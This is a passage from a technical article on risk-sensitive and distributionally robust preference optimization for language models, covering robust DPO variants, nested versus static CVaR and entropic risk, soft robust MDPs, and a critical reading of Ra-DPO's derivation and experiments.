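| Total variation, radius ρ | (1 − ρ) × mean of the highest 1 − ρ share of losses + ρ × highest loss |
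| Wasserstein, small radius ρ | E[ℓ] + ρ√(E[‖∇ℓ‖²]), approximately |
| Chi-squared on each label | E[ℓ] + E[√(ρq(1 − q)) \|m\|], while p stays between 0 and 1 |
| Label flips, up to ρ | E[ℓ] + ρE[max(m, 0)] |

### Why the order of play is harmless

Here the adversary's penalty doesn't depend on the policy, whereas the penalty for reweighting outputs did, which is why the policy had to move first. With an ensemble, the objective is linear in the policy's probabilities minus a KL penalty, so it is concave in the policy. It is also convex in the adversary's weights, so the minimax theorem applies and it doesn't matter who moves first. The same argument covers an adversary over prompts.

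For preference pairs, concavity depends on how we parameterize the policy. In a *log-linear* policy, log π(y) is a weighted sum of fixed features of y, up to a normalizer. The normalizer cancels within a pair, so the DPO loss is convex in the feature weights and its negative is concave. The average loss is also linear in the adversary's distribution, so the game has an equilibrium when the feature weights are bounded.

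At equilibrium, the robust policy is a best response to the adversary's distribution, so robust DPO gives the same policy as ordinary DPO on the adversary's version of the dataset. In the label example, ordinary DPO produces the gap of 0.37 when trained on data in which 59% of people prefer A to B. Training against an adversary fixed at its equilibrium choice therefore recovers the robust policy here, unlike in the game over outputs.

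Convexity can fail when the comparisons come from the policy being trained. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) lets the adversary shift every preference probability by up to ρ, which adds ρE|m| to the loss. For log-linear policies, the penalty on each pair is convex, but its average over pairs sampled from the policy is not, as a one-parameter counterexample in the paper shows. The paper's algorithm is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) perturbs rankings of several outputs, and its objective stays convex when the lists are fixed.

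A real language model isn't log-linear, so its training problem isn't convex even on fixed data. Xu and colleagues describe alternating updates of the policy and adversary as unstable at the scale of language models, so they use approximations. Robustness may also require more data. With n comparisons, their bound on the error in the robust policy's parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

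### Experiments

The table compares plain DPO with robust versions. All figures are percentages, but they measure different things and are comparable only within a row.

| Source | Model and test | Plain DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 62 | 75 (KL) |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, multistep reasoning | 44 | 36 (KL) |
| Mandal and colleagues | Gemma-2B, test set like the training data | 60.9 | 64.5 (total variation, ρ = 1) |
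| Mandal and colleagues | Gemma-2B, MT Bench | 61.1 | 64.4 (total variation, ρ = 0.4) |
| Kim, Verma and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, win rate, 30% label noise | 28.2 | 27.8 (label noise) |
| Kim, Verma and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, win rate, 60% label noise | 21.8 | 24.1 (label noise) |
| Jian and Yang | Qwen2.5-0.5B, shifted preferences | 82.6 | 84.2 (Wasserstein) |
| Jian and Yang | LLaMA-3.2-1B, shifted preferences | 87.4 | 86.7 (Wasserstein) |

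The largest gain is in instruction following, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also improved, from 55% to 74%. The same 8-billion-parameter model got worse at multistep reasoning, so the KL method did not help in every case.

In the total variation experiments, the robust model beat plain DPO by as much on data like the training set as on MT Bench. Plain DPO optimizes for the training distribution, so robustness to a shift can't fully explain the lead. The extra weight on difficult pairs may have made training more effective. At ρ = 1, where the adversary can put all its weight on the worst pair in a batch, accuracy on a third test set fell from 69.2% to 64.5%.

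Kim, Verma and colleagues write that their method beats the alternatives on reward-model metrics at every noise level, but in their own figures for 30% noise, its best setting won 27.8% of comparisons, while plain DPO won 28.2% and Dr. DPO, an earlier robust method, won 29.1%. The method's advantage at 60% noise also needs careful interpretation. With that much noise, only 40% of labels support a preference that was originally unanimous. Most labels therefore favor the wrong response, and a method can do well by learning less from them.

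Jian and Yang's comparison is a useful check because they tested other groups' methods, although they were promoting their own. Their test changed the mix of topics, the wording of prompts and the preferences at once. The Wasserstein method beat plain DPO on the smaller model, but on LLaMA-3.2-1B plain DPO had the higher average accuracy in all five test conditions, four of which included a shift.

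## Does the duality hold when text is generated token by token?

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so an adversary could reweight the probabilities of whole responses once or reweight those of the next token at every step. The two adversaries are equivalent for entropic risk, but for CVaR the step-by-step adversary defines a different risk measure.

### Static and nested risk

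A *static* risk measure scores the finished response. A *nested* risk measure works backwards from the end. It replaces the random reward that follows each partial response with a certainty equivalent, then treats those certainty equivalents as the rewards of the token before. For a response of two tokens with first token z,

U_nested(r) = U over z of { U(r given z) }.

Suppose the reference model in the running example begins with "Sure" 70% of the time and then completes A with probability 6/7 or C with probability 1/7. Otherwise it begins with "Sorry" and gives B. The overall probabilities of A, B and C are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

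At τ = 0.2, the worst fifth of the responses that begin with "Sure" consists of 5/7 C and 2/7 A, with a mean of −2.57. "Sure" is the worse first token and has a probability above 0.2, so the nested CVaR is also −2.57, while the static CVaR is −2.

| Risk measure | Static U | Nested U |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared, κ = 1 | −0.340 | −0.348 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1 | −1.79 | −1.79 |
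| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | −2.00 | −2.57 |

The nested CVaR depends on how the software divides text into tokens. If each output were a single token, the nested CVaR would be −2, even though each output would be as likely as before.

### Time consistency

Suppose two plans are identical up to some later moment, and at that moment a risk measure would rank the first at least as high as the second, whatever has happened by then. The measure is *time-consistent* if it also ranks the first at least as high now. CVaR with a fixed tail fraction is not time-consistent.

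On another prompt, the model begins with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Well" 20% of the time. After "Sure", it always gives A. Two policies differ only in what they give after "Well". The cautious policy always gives B, and the gambling policy gives A 90% of the time and C 10%.

| CVaR at τ = 0.2 | Cautious policy | Gambling policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | 0 | 0.5 |
| After "Well" | 0 | −1.5 |

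CVaR ranks the gamble above B before the first token but below B after "Well", even though the two policies are identical after "Sure". At the start, the worst fifth of outcomes is everything that follows "Well", so CVaR is the mean over that branch. Once the model has written "Well", CVaR covers only the worst fifth of that branch, and C makes up half of it. The entropic certainty equivalent at θ = 1 favours the cautious policy at both times, with 0.70 against −0.37 at the start and 0 against −1.76 after "Well".

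Nested measures are time-consistent by construction. Coache and Jaimungal cite a theorem of Andrzej Ruszczyński that gives the converse. Every time-consistent way of scoring a sequence of costs is a nest of one-step risk measures under two mild conditions: a cost already known adds to the score unchanged, and a sequence of zeros has zero risk.

### One budget or many

The chain rule of KL divergence explains why entropic risk nests. If q₁ and π₁ are the distributions of the first token and q₂ and π₂ those of the rest given that token, then

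KL(q‖π) = KL(q₁‖π₁) + E_q₁[KL(q₂‖π₂)].

The entropic adversary minimizes E_q[r] + KL(q‖π)/θ. By the chain rule for KL, it can choose the distribution q₂ of the remaining text separately after each first token. The minimum for each first token is the entropic certainty equivalent of the reward given that token. The adversary then chooses the first-token distribution q₁ with these certainty equivalents as rewards. Its density ratio for token z after text s is exp(−θ(U(s, z) − U(s))), where U(s) is the certainty equivalent of the reward given s.

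In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, the adversary raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.70 to 0.95, which gives a KL of 0.20. After "Sure", it raises the probability of C from 0.14 to 0.96, which gives a KL of 1.71. Since the adversary generates "Sure" 95% of the time, the second step contributes 1.63, and the total is the 1.83 computed earlier for whole responses.

The static CVaR adversary has a single cap of 1/τ on the density ratio of the whole response, which is the product of the ratios of its tokens. Whatever it uses on the first token, it cannot use later. If it gives the first token a ratio w₁, the remaining cap is 1/(τw₁), so

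CVaR_τ(r) = min over w₁ of E_π[w₁ CVaR_(τw₁)(r given z)],

where w₁ averages to one and never exceeds 1/τ. In the example, the adversary lowers "Sure" from 0.7 to 0.5, a ratio of 5/7. The tail fraction after "Sure" therefore shrinks from 0.2 to 1/7, which is exactly the probability of C, and the adversary can put all the remaining weight on C. The two ratios are 5/7 and 7, and their product is 5.

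The nested adversary can make each token up to 5 times as likely as under π0, given the tokens before it. It sets the probability of "Sure" to 1 and the probability of C after "Sure" to 5/7. This makes C 7.1 times as likely overall as under π0, while the static cap allows at most 5 times. The gap grows with length. At τ = 0.95 and 500 tokens, the static cap is 1.05, but the product of the nested caps is more than 100 billion.

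*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* prefers nested measures because the best policy for a static measure may depend on the history, not just the current state. This objection is weak for text because a language model already conditions on the whole prefix, which determines how much of the cap the adversary has left.

### Soft robust decision processes

In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), an agent in state s takes action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a random next state drawn from transition probabilities P(s, a). A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count less. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, define the risk-sensitive value of a policy by

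V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ U_P(s,a)(V) ],

where U_P(s,a)(V) is the certainty equivalent of the next state's value. In the *soft robust* version, the agent averages over next states as usual, but an adversary replaces P with other transition probabilities P̂ at every step and pays a penalty γD(P̂, P).

The two problems have the same values when D is the penalty function of the risk measure. The worst-case formula gives U_P(V) = min over P̂ of { E_P̂[V] + D(P̂, P) }, which turns one recursion into the other. Since γ is below 1, the recursion has only one solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that an adversary who may change its transitions over time does no better than one who always responds the same way to a given state and action. If D is zero inside a permitted set and infinite outside it, the problem becomes the standard robust MDP.

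Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy rule, and a penalty that doesn't depend on the policy. It also assumes that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Researchers make this last assumption because finding the worst case over a general set of permitted transitions is NP-hard even when the policy is fixed, as Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2022) explain in *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs*. They study a middle case where the actions in one state share a divergence budget but different states have separate budgets. Dynamic programming still works there, although the optimal policies may all be randomized. A budget shared across successive steps, like the static CVaR cap, does not split into separate budgets for each state.

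In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, an agent moves around a ring of 14 states. Each move has a 0.01 probability of missing its target by one state in each direction. At θ = 0.1, the best policy stays at the state with the highest reward, which is next to large losses. At θ = 1, it settles in a safer region with a lower reward. When the probability of a miss in each direction rises to 0.15, it moves to the safest region. All the risk comes from the transitions.

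### Text has no random transitions

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the next state is always the same text with that token appended. The certainty equivalent of a fixed number is that number, so U drops out of the recursion and V is the ordinary mean reward. An adversary that can only reweight possible next states has no effect, because there is only one. The theorem still holds, but for text it equates two risk-neutral problems.

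The model's own sampling is the only randomness left, and the definition of Zhang and colleagues treats it risk-neutrally, because the average over actions lies outside U. They contrast this with the *Markov risk measure*, which applies U to the next state after both the action and the transition are random. The adversary of Coache and Jaimungal likewise reweights actions and next states together. For text, that recursion becomes

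V(s) = U over z ~ π(·|s) of V(s, z),

which is the nested measure from the start of this section. The adversary's penalty now depends on the policy again, and this costs a guarantee. For their own definition, where values are linear in the policy's probabilities at each state, Zhang and colleagues prove that exact policy gradients reach the global optimum if every policy visits every state. They cite a result of Audrey Huang and colleagues that this can fail for Markov risk measures. The CVaR objective that got stuck at a poor local optimum in the one-step game is a failure of the same kind.

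If the nested measure is applied to the regularized return instead, risk aversion does not change the best policy, just as for whole responses. The earlier argument applies at the last token and then at each token before it, so every optimized certainty equivalent gives each prefix s the value V(s) = β log E_π0[exp(V(s, z)/β)]. In the example with β = 1, the value is 0.85 after "Sure" and, at the start, the same 0.66 as before.

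### Ra-DPO's objective and token policy

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* applies nested risk to preference data. Its method, Ra-DPO, starts from a recursion with a risk function Φ:

Q(s, z) = Φ(V(s, z)) and V(s) = E_z~π[Q(s, z)],

where V of a finished response is its reward. At each prefix, the policy maximizes the mean over next tokens of the *advantage*, which is Q minus a baseline for that prefix, minus β times the KL divergence between its next-token distribution and the reference model's. The solution has the usual form,

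π*(z|s) = π0(z|s) exp(Q(s, z)/β)/Z(s).

Here Q is computed with the reference model writing the rest of the response, so π* improves each token as if no later token would improve. With a risk-neutral Q and β = 1, the probability of "Sure" in the example rises from 0.70 to 0.76, whereas the best policy for whole responses raises it to 0.84. If Q were instead the CVaR of the reference model's continuation at τ = 0.2, the probability of "Sure" would fall to 0.15. But the same formula, applied at the next token, makes the trained model follow "Sure" with A 99.9% of the time, which almost removes the risk that made it avoid "Sure".

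The loss compares two responses through their implied rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β[log w(y₁) + R(y₁)] − β[log w(y₂) + R(y₂)]), with w = π/π0.

The new term R(y) is the *sequential risk ratio*. At each position of the response, it applies Φ to log(π0(z|s)/π(z|s)), with the token z drawn from the reference model, and sums the results. Ordinary DPO has no such term. R appears because Ra-DPO measures advantages against the reference model's continuation, and it would appear even without risk aversion. It also takes little compute, because both models output a probability for every possible next token, so there is no need to estimate the tail from a small batch.

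### Where the randomness enters

In the recursion, Φ acts on V(s, z), the value of a single text. This value is one number, so Φ leaves it unchanged, and the average over tokens, taken outside Φ, is risk-neutral. Taken literally, the recursion therefore gives the ordinary mean reward for every Φ. The soft robust theorem is trivial for text for the same reason.

The risk measure Φ takes effect later, in the proof of the loss. The advantage subtracts Φ(V(s)), where V(s) is an average over tokens. The proof replaces V(s) with Q(s, z) for a random token z from the reference model, so Φ then acts on a random variable. Without the replacement, Φ would have no effect and R would be the sum over positions of KL(π0‖π). The loss would then be the same as that of TDPO, an earlier token-level version of DPO that Ra-DPO is meant to improve on.

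The proof also rewrites −Φ(log(π/π0)) as Φ(log(π0/π)), which is valid for a mean but not for a risk-averse Φ. If Φ is a certainty equivalent, minus Φ is a risk measure, so the Φ in the loss has to treat drift from the reference model as a cost. For entropic risk, this gives

(1/θ) log E_π0[(π0/π)^θ] = D_(1+θ)(π0‖π),

the Rényi divergence of order 1 + θ from the policy to the reference model at that position. By the worst-case formula, an adversary reweights the reference model's tokens towards those that training has made less likely. It never touches the reward. The Rényi distance in the whole-response identity was measured to π* and left the optimum alone, but Ra-DPO's ratio measures the distance to π0, so changing Φ changes the drift penalty and the policy that best fits the preferences.

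The paper's appendix defines entropic risk with the opposite sign. Inserting log(π0/π) into that definition gives ((θ − 1)/θ) D_θ(π‖π0), which reverses the direction of the divergence. The appendix version grows when the policy makes a token much more likely, whereas the first version grows when the policy nearly drops a token. The table uses the policy (0.72, 0.24, 0.04) and treats the three outputs as next tokens.

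| Φ | Ratio at one position | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | KL(π0‖π) | 0.049 |
| Entropic, θ = 5, drift as a cost | D_6(π0‖π) | 0.478 |
| Entropic, θ = 5, appendix formula | 0.8 D_5(π‖π0) | 0.093 |
| CVaR, largest 5% of log ratios | mean of log(π0/π) over that tail | 0.916 |

Minimizing the first version of the loss, Ra-DPO₁, encourages drift on the preferred response, where a larger R raises the predicted preference, and discourages it only on the rejected response. The second version, Ra-DPO₂, blocks the gradient through the preferred response's ratio and multiplies the difference between the two ratios by a weight. Training can then reduce the loss only through the ordinary DPO term or by lowering drift on the rejected response.

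### Experiments with Ra-DPO

The paper compares Ra-DPO with DPO, PPO, two versions of TDPO and KTO, a method based on a psychological model of how people value gains and losses. In the film review experiments with GPT-2 Large, Ra-DPO₁ with CVaR predicted the preferred response at least as accurately as TDPO and drifted less from the reference model. The main experiments trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on a public dataset of 170,000 dialogues. They varied the weight on the ratio from 0.3 to 0.9, the CVaR parameter from 0.95 to 0.99 and θ from 5 to 9. According to the paper, Ra-DPO₂ almost always had the highest accuracy and the lowest drift.

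One comparison used the 1.4-billion-parameter model with three random seeds and a weight of 0.5. The paper describes Ra-DPO's accuracy in this comparison only as comparable to the baseline's, but reports more stable training and consistently low drift. The reduction in drift is therefore better supported than the gain in accuracy.

The paper also reports win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, adjusted for the length of the responses.

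| Method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 44.7% |
| KTO | 50.2% |
| PPO | 51.9% |
| TDPO₂ | 52.2% |
| TDPO₁ | 53.0% |
| Ra-DPO₁ | 53.9% |
| Ra-DPO₂ | 55.7% |

The reported error on each figure is between 0.4 and 0.6 points. Six of the seven methods won more than half of their comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, although they started from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. The judge was an open chat model with 12 billion parameters. Because it preferred their answers to those of a far stronger model, its verdicts are weak evidence of quality, and the order of the methods may reflect its biases.

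The paper set β = 0.1 for every method that has the parameter and reports no other value, so it did not tune β for the baselines. Raising β in plain DPO also reduces drift. At the same weight, a ratio that treats higher drift as worse is never smaller than TDPO's KL term, and in the table above it is 10 to 19 times as large. Ra-DPO's lower drift may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than from its emphasis on the tail. A fair test would vary β for each method and compare accuracy at equal drift.

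The paper also lists as a limitation that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content, because the risk it targets is the loss of reasoning ability when a model drifts from its reference. For harmful outputs, the paper recommends adding risk measures to methods that model a separate cost.
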